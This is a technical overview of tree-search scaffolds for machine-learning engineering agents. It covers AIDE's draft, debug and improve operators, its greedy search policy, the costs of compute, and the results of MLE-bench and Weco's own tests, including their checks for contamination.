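# Tree-search scaffolds for machine-learning engineering agents

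## Background: building a model as a search over programs

Machine-learning engineering means using data to build a program that makes predictions, such as next week's sales, the species in a photograph, or the search suggestion a user will click. Since about 2024, researchers have built agents that do this work with a large language model. The model writes a program, a computer runs and scores it, and the next program builds on the better of the earlier ones. Many of these agents store their attempts as a tree and follow a fixed rule for choosing which attempt to develop next. When such an agent does well, the reason may be the language model, the rule, or just the hours of computing it used, and much of the research is about determining which.

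### The engineer's loop

A human engineer starts with a dataset and a metric, the formula used to grade the predictions. The engineer cleans the data, decides which columns to feed the model and in what form, and picks a type of model. The engineer then trains the model, which means the computer adjusts its internal numbers until it fits the examples. After checking the model on examples it has not seen, the engineer changes something and repeats the process. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes the same loop for the large search-ranking models at Meta. Engineers there form a hypothesis, write it as a code change, train, and evaluate, and they often rely on intuition to decide what to try next.

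A small bicycle-rental prediction task shows why the checking needs care. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, included it among the tests of their agent. It comes from a competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Competitors get two years of hourly records, which include the number of bicycles rented for only the first 19 days of each month. For the remaining days, competitors must predict the rental counts from records of the weather, the temperature and whether the day was a holiday. The metric compares the logarithms of the predicted and actual counts, so predicting 10 rentals when there were 20 is penalized about as much as predicting 100 when there were 200.

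The days from the 20th onward are the test data. Only the organisers have the answers for those days, and the score on them, the test score, decides the grade. The engineer therefore has to estimate the test score, usually by splitting the labelled days into training data (days 1 to 14, say) and validation data (days 15 to 19). The engineer trains the model on the training data and uses its score on the validation data, the validation score, to guide every revision.

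The validation score can be misleadingly good if the engineer holds back random hours instead of a block of days. Every held-back hour then has close neighbours in the training data, and the model can fill the gap between them, whereas on the real test days the last known count may be twelve days old. A cruder mistake is to use the labelled file's columns for rentals by casual users and rentals by registered users, which add up to the count being predicted. A program that uses them will look perfect on the validation data but fail on the test data, which lacks both columns.

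All of this also applies to an agent. *MLExpert* (2026) uses a typical set-up, in which each attempt is a complete pipeline from data processing to predictions. The agent builds its own validation check, hidden test labels determine the final grade, and the whole run has a time limit.

### Backbone, scaffold, operator, search policy

The language model inside such a system is the backbone. The program around it is the scaffold, which some papers call the "harness". The scaffold prompts the backbone, runs the returned code and determines what happens next. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the source code of 13 open-source software engineering agents. Its definition of the scaffold covers the control loop, the tools available to the model, the record of past steps and the method for fitting that record into the model's input.

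A candidate is a complete program that trains a model and produces predictions. An operator is a prompted action that makes a new candidate, for example by drafting one from scratch, repairing one that crashed or improving one that works. A search policy is the rule that picks which candidate to work on next. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as policies that move among candidates by applying operators. Each candidate becomes a node in a tree, linked to the one it was made from. In *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026), a node holds its parent, the hypothesis under test, the code, the logs, the score and the depth in the tree.

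Suppose two first drafts for the bicycle task, a linear model and a set of decision trees, have validation errors of 0.90 and 0.50. Greedy search always refines the best candidate so far, so it applies the improving operator to the decision trees. The backbone adds a column that separates rush hour on working days from the same hour on holidays, and the error falls to 0.44. That child is now the best candidate, so it becomes the next parent. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) balances high-scoring branches against rarely visited ones, so it would eventually return to the linear model and try to improve it.

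### One long conversation, or many separate candidates

A tree is only one way to organise the work. The more common design goes back to Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*. At each step the model reads its context, which is the full list of everything so far,

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

where each *o* is an observation and each *a* an action, and then produces the next action. Yao and colleagues let the model write "thoughts" as well. A thought changes nothing in the outside world but joins the context and shapes later steps. They tried this on question answering, a text game and a mock shopping site, and the loop has since spread to programming: seven of the 13 scaffolds in Rombaut's sample use it as their main control structure.

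The drawback is that the conversation keeps growing. If every step adds *k* tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), the model reads *tk* tokens at step *t* and *kT(T+1)/2* tokens over *T* steps. After 100 steps of 1,000 tokens each, the conversation is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has read about five million in total. Providers charge less for text that a model has just read, which reduces the expense. Only one of Rombaut's 13 scaffolds lets the history grow until the model's limit stops the run. The others summarise it, cut it or keep it short by design.

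A long history can also make the output worse. The first version of the Meta agent received its full, unstructured record of experiments, and 33.8% of its edits were malformed. Li and colleagues then replaced the record with a list of failed ideas and a few recent successes, and added strict rules for the output format. The share of malformed edits fell to 0.8%. Because they made both changes at once, the effect of each is unknown.

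Jiang and colleagues took the other approach with AIDE, the first of the tree-search agents covered here. Their scaffold stores all candidates outside the conversation and shows the backbone model one at a time, with a short summary of the rest. Each call is then a small, local problem, and the scaffold relies on the scores to track how well earlier candidates did.

How much this still matters is in dispute. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, point out that machine-learning engineering takes many hours, but it is less clear that it takes many tokens. A four-hour training run may add only a few lines to a conversation, and context windows of a million tokens are now affordable. They also note that early scaffolds had to run code for the backbone because a bare chat call cannot run anything. A coding agent can run code itself, since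 it is a backbone that works in one session with direct access to files and a command line. Two of the original reasons for an elaborate scaffold have therefore weakened since 2024. A tree still offers an explicit comparison of candidates by score and an easy way to return to an old one.

### The optimization problem

That comparison rests on a particular view of the task. Jiang and colleagues write it as

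$$s^{*} = \arg\max_{s \in S} h(s).$$

*S* is the space of all possible programs, *h* assigns each program a number, usually its validation score (with the sign reversed if the metric is an error), and *s*\* is the program with the highest number. An agent can't list every program in *S* or follow a gradient from one program to a better one, so it can only propose a program, run it and check the number.

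In machine-learning agents of the AIDE type, every node in the search tree is a finished solution and every link is a revision, so the goal is to find a good node. The path to that node matters only as the way the program came about. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets designs of this kind apart. In much of the work on reasoning, by contrast, a node is often a half-finished chain of thought, and the goal is to find a good path to an answer.

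The formula assumes that each candidate can be scored on its own. Jiang and colleagues call *h* "stateless", meaning that the score depends only on the program, not on anything that happened earlier. This lets a scaffold compare candidates from distant branches, drop failures without loss and run several programs at once. The assumption nearly holds for the bicycle task, but each program may choose its own validation split. If one candidate uses days 15 to 19 for validation and another uses random hours, their scores are not directly comparable.

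The stronger assumption is that the validation score is reliable. Write the score as *h(s) = g(s) + e(s)*, where *g* is the program's true quality and *e* is luck from which days landed in the validation set and which random numbers started the training. Choosing the program with the highest *h* favors programs with high *e*. If 10 candidates were equally good and their luck followed a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the winner's score would overstate its quality by about 1.5σ on average. With 100 candidates the figure is 2.5σ, and with 1,000 it is 3.2σ. A longer search finds better programs but also luckier ones, so it can discard a slightly better program that had worse luck. The generalization gap is the performance lost because the candidate with the best validation score is not the one with the best test score.

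Li and colleagues guarded against luck by adding a "variance probe", a run that measures training noise, to each round of experiments. They accepted a candidate only if it beat the probe by a set margin. The margin could not correct a flaw in their first metric, which was built on predicted clicks. That metric overweighted easy cases in which the user was heading to a known destination anyway, and gains on it did not reliably carry over to real users. They built a new objective with a weight of 0.7 on what users do after the click and 0.3 on the click itself. The final model raised search volume by 0.23% in a live test, but it also made the page slower to appear because *h* did not include speed.

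### What older automated machine learning searched

*Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research* (2026) describes search over candidate solutions as a classical approach and says the novelty is in the proposal operator, the step that generates the next candidate. Automated machine learning, or AutoML, had long run such searches, but over options that people specified in advance. For example, H2O AutoML, a standard tool that Jiang and colleagues used as a baseline, tries six families of algorithms, samples settings at random from a predefined grid, and combines the best models.

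Neural architecture search did the same for the layout of neural networks. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) describes a well-known search space that amounts to 40 choices, each from a short list of building blocks. It notes that prior knowledge makes the space smaller and the search easier, but also introduces human bias and may rule out anything people have not thought of. In an early attempt to avoid this bias, *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) evolved whole learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations. However, its search used no knowledge of how people write such programs, and a language model supplies a great deal of it.

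In March 2026, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues directly tested whether the freedom to write any program improves results, in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* The task was to improve the training of a small language model from a starting error of about 0.991. Classical optimizers could adjust 14 settings within fixed ranges, such as the number of layers (4 to 24) and several learning rates. Some language-model methods worked with the same 14 settings, and another could edit the training code freely. Each method had 24 hours of GPU time and three repetitions.

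| Method | Search space | Best error (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model suggests settings (Qwen3.5-27B) | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Language model edits code (Qwen3.5-27B) | any code | 0.9814 |
| Language model edits code (Claude Opus 4.6) | any code | 0.9770 |
| Best purely classical optimizer (TPE) | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Classical optimizer assisted by Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

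The smaller language model did worse than random search when it could only choose from a fixed menu of settings. It did much better when it could edit the code freely, and a stronger model did about as well as the best classical method. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the stronger model still falls short, but the difference is 0.0002, about a tenth of the spread between repeated runs. The task also suits classical methods, because someone had already written a good training program and listed its main settings at the top.

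The agent in the Meta campaign made structural changes that the team had never tried, including a learned gate inside the ranking model. But the largest single gain came from lowering one existing setting from 0.02 to 0.005. An older tool could have found that change if someone had included the setting in its search space.

### Inference compute and experiment compute

A search over programs splits its budget between two kinds of compute. Inference compute is used to run the backbone and is usually counted in tokens or dollars. Experiment compute is used to train and evaluate the candidates and is usually counted in GPU-hours (one graphics processor working for one hour).

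Running candidate programs can take far more compute than calling the backbone language model. Over 31 days, the Meta agent completed 1,097 candidate runs on 64 GPUs each. Including noise probes and failed jobs, the campaign used about 360,000 GPU-hours. The loop called the backbone nominally nine times per round for 131 rounds, or fewer than 1,200 times in all.

For one machine the number of candidates is roughly

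$$N \approx \frac{T}{t_b + t_e},$$

where *T* is the total time, *t_b* the time the backbone needs to write a candidate and *t_e* the time to train and score it. Ferreira and colleagues used five-minute training runs, which allow about 300 candidates in a day. The median run at Meta took 3.54 hours from submission to result, which allows six. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, speak of an "execution bottleneck" and cite runs of up to nine hours on MLE-bench, a benchmark built from Kaggle competitions. At that length a day holds two.

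With only six candidates, a better search policy makes little difference, and the result depends almost entirely on the quality of each proposal. A faster backbone model barely helps either. If writing a candidate takes five minutes and training it takes three and a half hours, halving the writing time saves about 1% of the total, compared with 25% if training also takes five minutes.

Adding machines widens the search tree much faster than it deepens it. Meta's second system trained about seven candidates side by side, which multiplied the number of ideas it could test. But each round still took between five and six hours on average, and a candidate can build only on results that are already in.

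Studies also differ in how they count training and inference toward the budget. Ferreira and colleagues counted only training time. *MLExpert* limits total time, and *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research* allots a number of evaluations, with one call to the backbone for each. The choice can determine which method wins. Under the same time limit, a scaffold that spends ten minutes on inference before every five-minute training run can try only a third as many candidates if inference counts.

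## AIDE: greedy tree search with three operators

AIDE, short for AI-Driven Exploration, comes from the company Weco, which released it as open source in April 2024. Jiang and colleagues published the full description in February 2025. AIDE's prompts, search policy and tree take up about 500 lines of Python.

### The loop

AIDE stores its attempts in a solution tree, *T*. The root is an empty program, *s*₀, and every other node holds one candidate and its score. Step *n* of a run goes as follows:

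1. The coding operator, *f*, takes a base candidate *s* and a summary of the tree, Σ(*T*), and writes a new candidate, *sₙ*.
2. The evaluator, *h*, runs *sₙ* and returns its score, *vₙ*.
3. The scaffold adds *sₙ* and *vₙ* to the tree as a new node, with a link from *s*.
4. The search policy, π, picks the base candidate for the next step.

In symbols,

$$s_n = f(s, \Sigma(T_{n-1})), \qquad v_n = h(s_n), \qquad s \leftarrow \pi(T_n).$$

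When the steps run out, AIDE returns the candidate with the highest score. The search policy is hard-coded, so the backbone model writes the programs but never chooses which one to work on next.

Each candidate does most of the measuring that the formula assigns to *h*. The prompt tells the backbone to write a program that holds back part of the data and prints a score on it. A separate call to a language model then reads the printed output and records, in a short form, whether the run failed, what it found, the value of the metric, and whether lower is better. If the program crashed or printed no number, AIDE marks the candidate as broken.

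AIDE therefore has no validation check of its own. If a candidate for the bicycle task holds out random hours instead of a block of days, AIDE records the inflated score and builds on it. The drafting prompt instructs the backbone to keep the evaluation the same across drafts, but the scaffold doesn't enforce this.

### Draft, debug, improve

AIDE chooses an operator based on the base candidate. It drafts a new candidate if the base is the empty root, debugs the base if it is broken, and improves it if it works.

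The drafting prompt asks for a plan of three to five sentences and a complete program in a single file. It tells the backbone to start simple, without combining several models or searching over settings, and to avoid repeating an earlier draft's approach. The debugging prompt contains the broken program and its output and asks for a repair that keeps the overall approach.

The improving prompt contains a working program and asks for exactly one "atomic" change, such as a different optimizer or a penalty against overfitting. The difference in score then measures the effect of that change. If the backbone swapped the model and added three columns at once, and the score rose by 0.02, the new model might have raised it by 0.05 and the columns lowered it by 0.03.

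This rule can make AIDE miss changes that help only in pairs. For example, a larger network may overfit unless it is combined with a stronger regularization penalty. The larger network alone scores worse than its parent, so the greedy policy drops it, and AIDE never tries it with the stronger penalty. The backbone could propose both changes in one step only by ignoring its instructions.

AIDE also gives the backbone a short data preview, which *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes as containing the file tree, the dimensions of each table, and a summary of the columns with example values. For the bicycle task, the preview shows that the columns for casual and registered rentals appear in the training file but not in the test file. The backbone learns little else about the data before it writes a program, because the prompts tell it not to propose any exploratory analysis. In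 the released code, the drafting and debugging prompts include the preview but the improving prompt does not, so when improving a program the backbone has to infer the data's layout from the parent program.

### The search policy and its settings

The policy drafts new candidates until the tree holds the required number of drafts. After that, with a set probability, it picks a broken candidate that has no children yet and debugs it. Otherwise, or if there is nothing to debug, it picks the working candidate with the highest validation score. If no candidate works, it goes back to drafting.

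Weco AI's open-source package, *AIDE ML*, runs for 20 steps by default. The first five are drafts, and the other 15 are repairs and improvements. The default model is still GPT-4 Turbo, which dates from the time of AIDE's release. The default debugging probability is 0.5, so about half of the steps go to repairs while a repairable candidate exists. The default maximum debugging depth is 3.

The depth limit keeps AIDE from spending the whole run on one bug. Depth counts consecutive repairs, so a crashed draft has depth 0 and its first failed repair has depth 1. The code still allows a repair of a broken candidate at depth 3, so AIDE attempts at most four repairs in a row before abandoning the chain.

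Other researchers have run AIDE with settings very different from the default. *KompeteAI* (2025) lists a debugging probability of 1, a maximum depth of 20, and up to 2,000 steps within six hours. With these settings, AIDE has to deal with every repairable candidate before it can improve anything, and a single bug can use up 21 steps. Completing all 2,000 steps in six hours would leave about 11 seconds for each, so nearly any run would reach the time limit long before the step limit. A score for "AIDE" in a comparison table may therefore come from a search that behaves very differently from the default one.

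### A worked tree

The following run is invented. The metric is accuracy, so higher is better, and the policy makes three drafts instead of five.

| Step | Base candidate | Operator | Result | Best so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty root | draft | A = 0.81 | A |
| 2 | empty root | draft | B crashes | A |
| 3 | empty root | draft | C = 0.78 | A |
| 4 | B | debug | B2 = 0.83 | B2 |
| 5 | B2 | improve | D = 0.85 | D |
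| 6 | D | improve | E = 0.84 | D |
| 7 | D | improve | F = 0.86 | F |

At step 4 the policy randomly chose to debug B, the only broken candidate, rather than improve A. The repaired program, B2, was the best so far, so it became the next base. Step 6 produced a slightly worse program, so at step 7 the policy returned to D and tried a different change. An eighth step would start from F.

The policy will never return to C, however long the run goes on. It improves only the candidate with the highest score, and the highest score in the tree can't fall. AIDE therefore never improves a working candidate that isn't the best in the tree when it first appears, so C would have had to beat A's 0.81. A was the best for three steps but still got no children, because B2 overtook it before AIDE tried to improve it.

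This would be harmless if the first score of a draft were a good guide to what the draft could become. But C may be a neural network that needs several rounds of tuning to reach 0.90, while A and B are decision trees that start well and level off at 0.86. The scores after one attempt can't distinguish these cases. The dismissal of E is doubtful too. If the validation set has 1,000 rows, an accuracy of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.011, which is larger than the gap between D and E. (Both programs face the same rows, so they share some of that luck, and the comparison is somewhat better than the figure suggests.)

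Greedy search still has advantages when the budget is small. After five drafts, the default settings leave 15 steps. Dividing them evenly would give each draft three revisions, whereas a greedy policy can use all 15 to revise one draft repeatedly. This works better when gains come from many small refinements. It works worse when the best starting point looks mediocre at first, and the larger the budget, the more the policy misses by not exploring the other drafts.

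*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) plots the first 60 nodes of a tree that a simplified version of AIDE built for a programming contest task. Nearly all of them descend from a single draft.

### Short prompts and weak memory

AIDE keeps its prompts short by summarizing earlier candidates. For each working candidate, the summary includes the plan, two or three sentences on the findings, and the validation score, but no code.

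If a program and its output take 3,000 tokens and a summary entry takes 200, then after 20 working candidates a full history takes 60,000 tokens and AIDE's summary takes 4,000. The improving prompt contains this summary and the code of one parent.

However, the summary keeps growing and would reach 100,000 tokens at 500 candidates. The programs also get longer. Jiang and colleagues found that the code became steadily more complex over a run, after a slight dip at the start. In the simplified AIDE that Srikanth and colleagues used, the drafting and improving prompts grow even faster because they include the execution output of all earlier candidates. Separate candidates make short prompts possible, but someone still has to decide how much of the tree to summarize.

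The summary also leaves out the candidates' code, which would be useful. When the backbone improves F, it can read that C used a clever encoding of the calendar, but it would have to reimplement that encoding from a one-line description. AIDE has no operator that merges two candidates, so a good idea in one branch reaches another only if the backbone picks it up from the summary.

The summary leaves out broken candidates, and the debugging prompt contains only the task, the data preview, the broken program and its output. Au, Acherjee and colleagues point out in *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) that only the child that repairs a failed program sees the error, so other branches run into the same bug again. Suppose B crashed because the installed version of a library no longer accepts some argument. The repair fixes the problem in B2, but a later draft that uses the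 same library may well crash in the same way. A conversational agent would still have the error message in its history.

### Weco's own tests

Weco tested AIDE on Kaggle competitions in early 2024, with GPT-4 Turbo as the backbone. These results are now history, but they were the first evidence for the design. The main comparison used 16 competitions on tabular data, mostly small enough to run without a GPU. Jiang and colleagues report the share of human entrants that each method beat, averaged over the competitions:

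| Method | Human entrants beaten | Competitions above the human median | When the method stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 51.4% | 8 of 16 | not stated |
| Person using ChatGPT | 41.2% | 3 of 16 | first valid submission |
| H2O AutoML | 35.3% | 3 of 16 | after a 600-second search |
| AutoGPT | 32.3% | 0 of 16 | after 600 seconds |

AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent popular at the time, writes a plan and then carries it out with tools for files and code. The person using ChatGPT worked only from the competition's description and data pages.

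Across the 16 competitions, AIDE's results varied widely. It did best on the bicycle-rental task, where it ranked 262nd of 3,243 and beat 91.9% of entrants, and worst in a monthly practice competition from July 2021, where it beat 13.0%. Because the results varied so much and the competitions were few, the average of 51.4% has a standard error of about 5 points. Three of the eight results above the median were very close to it. On a larger set of 63 competitions, which included images and time series, AIDE beat an estimated 48.2% of entrants on average and finished above the median in 49.2% of the competitions. AIDE with GPT-4 Turbo therefore did about as well as the median Kaggle entrant.

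Inference with the backbone model cost less than $1.50 for most tasks and about $2.50 for the most expensive, at January and February 2024 prices. Training the candidates cost extra, though it can't have cost much for small tables.

The comparison with the other methods is weaker than the table suggests. H2O AutoML and AutoGPT had ten minutes each, but Jiang and colleagues don't report how long AIDE ran. The person using ChatGPT stopped as soon as a submission was valid, whereas AIDE kept refining programs that already worked. Some of AIDE's lead may therefore come from more time and more attempts. No baseline used AIDE's operators without its tree, so the results support the system as a whole but provide little evidence about greedy search.

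AIDE and the human entrants were also not always scored on the same test data. For the 16 tabular competitions, Weco submitted the predictions to Kaggle by hand, so the ranks are real. For the set of 63, the team held out part of each competition's training data, graded AIDE on that part, and looked up where the score would have fallen on the leaderboard. In a task like the bicycle one, a test set from the first 19 days of the month may be easier or harder than the days Kaggle used. AIDE also had less training data than the human competitors, which would tend to lower its score.

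Finally, GPT-4 Turbo may have seen some of these competitions and their posted solutions in training. Jiang and colleagues checked for this and found no significant correlation between AIDE's performance and how recent a competition was, but the results are so scattered that a moderate effect would be easy to miss. They acknowledge that only submissions to live competitions could settle the question.

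### From agent to reference scaffold

AIDE's lasting importance comes more from how other people used its code than from these scores. Weco AI calls the package a "reference build" and lists projects that use or extend it. OpenAI ran it on MLE-bench, where it won more medals than the other scaffolds in the first tests, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran it against human experts in RE-Bench. The Japanese company Sakana AI used it in a system that carries out research and writes papers, and researchers at Meta and at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built their own agents on it. Ko and colleagues describe AIDE as the base of most later machine-learning engineering agents. They ran it with five backbones to collect about 500,000 programs and their outputs as training data for a model that predicts what a program will print.

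Most of these successors keep the three operators and replace some other part. ML-Master, an agent from Shanghai, is typical. According to Au and colleagues, it still drafts, debugs and improves, but it picks candidates with a method inspired by Monte Carlo tree search and gives the backbone selected results from neighboring branches.

In September 2026, Srikanth and colleagues at Weco used a second agent to redesign AIDE. They began with the simplified AIDE, from which they had removed the parts specific to machine learning. The second agent rewrote its code, ran each new version on a set of tasks under a fixed dollar budget, and kept a rewrite only if it scored better on hidden data than the best version so far. In eight days it proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the average score from 0.703 to 0.778. The version that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.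 The 0.778 is probably somewhat inflated because the second agent selected rewrites by this score, but the final version also matched or beat the engineers' version on four outside benchmarks. Two more runs of the same procedure kept two and four rewrites.

The final agent no longer searches greedily. It drafts under five named strategies, among them a conservative one, an aggressive rewrite and an ensemble, and each candidate inherits the strategy of its parent. To choose a strategy, the agent mostly uses UCB1, a standard rule for dividing trials among options of unknown value. In its usual form, the rule picks the strategy *j* with the highest

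$$\bar{x}_j + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{n_j}},$$

where *x̄ⱼ* is the average result of the strategy so far, *nⱼ* is the number of times the agent has tried it, and *n* is the total number of trials. The second term grows while a strategy sits idle. If C in the invented run had a strategy of its own, the agent would eventually come back to it. Every five steps, the agent also takes the best candidate overall and develops it under a different strategy, so that it can leave a stalled line of work without throwing away the result.

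The loop also changed the agent's memory. The drafting and improving prompts now contain a compact summary of the starting program and the recent candidates, so their size stays roughly constant. This eventually made them seven times shorter than the simplified AIDE's on MLE-bench and about 50 times shorter on two other benchmarks. If at least 15% of the candidates have crashed, the agent adds up to three recurring error messages to the prompts, so it can use errors from one branch to avoid the same bugs in another.

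Srikanth and colleagues say it is unclear which of these changes produce the gains and which are leftovers from earlier steps. At least one change had no effect: a rule in the final agent meant to avoid choosing a candidate that scored well by luck. The rule subtracts points according to how far a candidate lies from the median of the top group, but this penalty leaves the ranking unchanged. As a result, when the researchers replayed the rule on the benchmark runs, they found it had never changed which candidate the agent chose.

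## MLE-bench: what more time, more attempts and new scaffolds bought

Weco chose the competitions for its own tests of AIDE. A larger test by outsiders followed in October 2024, when Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI ran AIDE and two other scaffolds on 75 Kaggle competitions in *MLE-bench*. OpenAI released the benchmark publicly and has kept a leaderboard of other developers' agents. The leaderboard's best medal rate, meaning the share of attempts that would have earned at least a Kaggle bronze medal, rose from 17% in October 2024 to 78% in February 2026.

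### The competitions and the medals

Chan and colleagues began with 5,673 finished Kaggle competitions, dropped those organized by users, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. The 75 they kept cover 15 types of problem, from detecting whale calls in recordings to finding ink in ancient scrolls. They sorted the competitions by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, not counting training time. The 22 Low competitions would take under two hours, the 38 Medium ones two to ten, and the 15 High ones more than ten.

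An agent gets the competition's description, the data and 24 hours on a machine with 36 virtual processor cores, 440 GB of memory and one Nvidia A10 GPU. It has to train a model that makes the predictions, and the rules forbid it from writing predictions from its own knowledge or looking up other people's solutions. The agent can check a submission's format on a local server any number of times, but the server never returns a score, so the agent has to rely on its own validation score.

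Where Kaggle has kept the test answers secret, Chan and colleagues made a new test set from the training data, as Weco had done for its larger set. They usually took 10% of the data and checked that an example submission scored about the same on both test sets.

Kaggle's medal rules depend on the number of teams. The benchmark applies them to every competition, including some in which Kaggle awarded no medals:

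| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100–249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | top 100 teams | top 50 teams | top 10 teams plus 0.2% |
| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 teams plus 0.2% |

AIDE's best result in Weco's tests, on the bicycle-rental task, would have earned a bronze medal, but its average result would not have earned any medal, regardless of how many teams competed. A submission that just misses bronze counts the same as a program that crashed, so the medal rate can jump when many results improve slightly, but enough to earn a medal.

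One pass through all 75 competitions takes up to 1,800 GPU-hours. For AIDE running on OpenAI's o1-preview, a pass also used 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens. Many developers therefore run only part of the benchmark. The Lite set consists of the 22 Low competitions and has 158 GB of data, compared with 3.3 TB for the full benchmark. Scores on it are much higher. AIDE with o1-preview won medals in 34.3% of its attempts at Low competitions, 8.8% at Medium ones and 10.0% at High ones.

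OpenAI used a different subset in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), the subset holds 30 of the most interesting and diverse competitions among those under 50 GB and under ten hours. Some runs lasted up to 100 hours instead of 24. OpenAI used the results to help judge whether a model could do the work of a mid-career research engineer. It was still reporting on a set of 30 competitions in April 2026. Scores from the system cards, the Lite subset and the full benchmark are not directly comparable.

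### The first results, from October 2024

In their first tests, Chan and colleagues compared scaffolds using GPT-4o, then compared models using AIDE. They made 36 attempts per competition with AIDE and GPT-4o, 16 with AIDE and o1-preview, and three with each of the other scaffold-model pairs.

| Scaffold | Backbone | Valid submission | Above human median | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | 82.8% | 29.4% | 16.9% |
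| AIDE | GPT-4o | 54.9% | 14.4% | 8.7% |
| AIDE | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.1% | 12.9% | 7.6% |
| AIDE | Llama 3.1 405B | 27.3% | 6.7% | 3.0% |
| OpenHands | GPT-4o | 52.0% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| MLAB | GPT-4o | 44.3% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

OpenHands and MLAB are general-purpose scaffolds that give the backbone tools for reading files and running commands. With the same backbone, AIDE won twice as many medals as OpenHands and about ten times as many as MLAB. Tree search may explain some of the difference, but so may running time. OpenHands and MLAB tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, although their instructions told them to improve the score for the full 24 hours. AIDE's code keeps prompting the backbone for improvements until the time runs out or the tree holds 500 nodes, so the backbone can't choose to stop early. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the search policy from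 the effect of running longer, and Chan and colleagues did not test a version of OpenHands that had to keep going.

MLE-bench also adapted AIDE to treat a program that writes no submission file as broken. This version uses the same debugging settings as the KompeteAI comparison. MLAB needed repairs too, because it often filled up its context by opening files thousands of lines long.

Replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview nearly doubled AIDE's medal rate. About half of that gain may come from submitting valid files more often. GPT-4o won medals with 16% of its valid submissions and o1-preview with 20%. If GPT-4o had produced valid files as often as o1-preview and still won medals with 16% of them, its medal rate would have been 13%. This estimate is probably too high, since the competitions where GPT-4o failed to produce a valid file were presumably harder.

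The results look worse than Weco's, in which AIDE beat the median entrant in about half of the competitions. Chan and colleagues estimate that the best models available when Weco announced AIDE would have passed the median on MLE-bench only about 10% of the time, and conclude that MLE-bench's competitions are harder than Weco's. No scaffold handled hardware and time limits well. Agents ran commands that overloaded the machine's memory or disk, which ended some runs early, and they rarely considered how long a program would take.

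### More attempts, more hours, more hardware

To measure the value of repeated attempts, Chan and colleagues used pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a competition wins a medal. If an agent has made *n* attempts at a competition and *c* of them won medals, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{\text{competitions}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts drawn at random from the *n* would all be failures. With two medals in ten attempts, for example, pass@1 is 20% and pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

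Six attempts roughly doubled the medal rate of both backbones. GPT-4o went from 8.7% to 17.0%, which matches a single attempt by o1-preview, and o1-preview reached 34.1% with eight attempts. If each GPT-4o attempt had an independent 8.7% chance of a medal in every competition, six attempts would produce a medal in 42% of them, far more than the observed 17.0%. The agent must therefore win medals often in some competitions and almost never in many others, where more attempts help little.

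The doubling is also an upper bound on what a user could get. Pass@k counts a competition as won if any of the k attempts wins a medal, and finding out which one did requires the hidden test answers. A real agent would have to choose among its six submissions by validation score and would sometimes choose wrong.

Longer runs helped less. Chan and colleagues gave AIDE with GPT-4o 100 hours per competition instead of 24, raised the limit to 5,000 nodes, and graded its best candidate every hour. It won many of its medals in the first couple of hours, then added others slowly, and ended with medals in 11.8% of competitions. The count sometimes fell because of the generalization gap, when AIDE switched to a candidate that did worse on the test data.

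Four separate 24-hour attempts take about as much total running time as one 100-hour run. Chan and colleagues don't report pass@4 in their text, but each extra attempt adds less than the one before, so the first three extra attempts must bring at least three-fifths of the gain from five. That puts pass@4 at about 13.7% or more, compared with 11.8% for the long run. Restarting seems to beat continuing, as one would expect of a greedy search that settles on one draft. But pass@4 benefits from oracle selection, which the long run lacks, and this could account for the whole difference.

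Changing the number of GPUs made no measurable difference to AIDE with GPT-4o, so compute for running experiments was not the bottleneck with this model. The agent won medals in 9.1% of attempts with no GPU (standard error 1 point), 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two (standard error 2 points). Chan and colleagues read several logs from the two-GPU runs and found no attempt to use the second GPU.

A later agent gained more points from extra time. PiEvolve, from Fractal AI Research, has two leaderboard entries from January 2026, with medal rates of 52.0% after 12 hours and 61.3% after 24. Doubling its time added 9 points, while quadrupling the time for AIDE with GPT-4o had added 3. The relative gains per doubling were similar, at 18% more medals for PiEvolve and about 16% more for AIDE, but with only two agents that may be a coincidence.

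### Had the models seen the answers?

As in Weco's tests, the backbones may have read posted solutions in training. To check for this, Chan and colleagues measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, using the average probability the model gave to each successive token. Familiarity did not correlate with performance. They also rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to hide where the tasks came from. The medal rate was 8.4% with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. They ran a plagiarism detector on every medal-winning program, and none was more than 60% similar to any of the top public notebooks for its competition.

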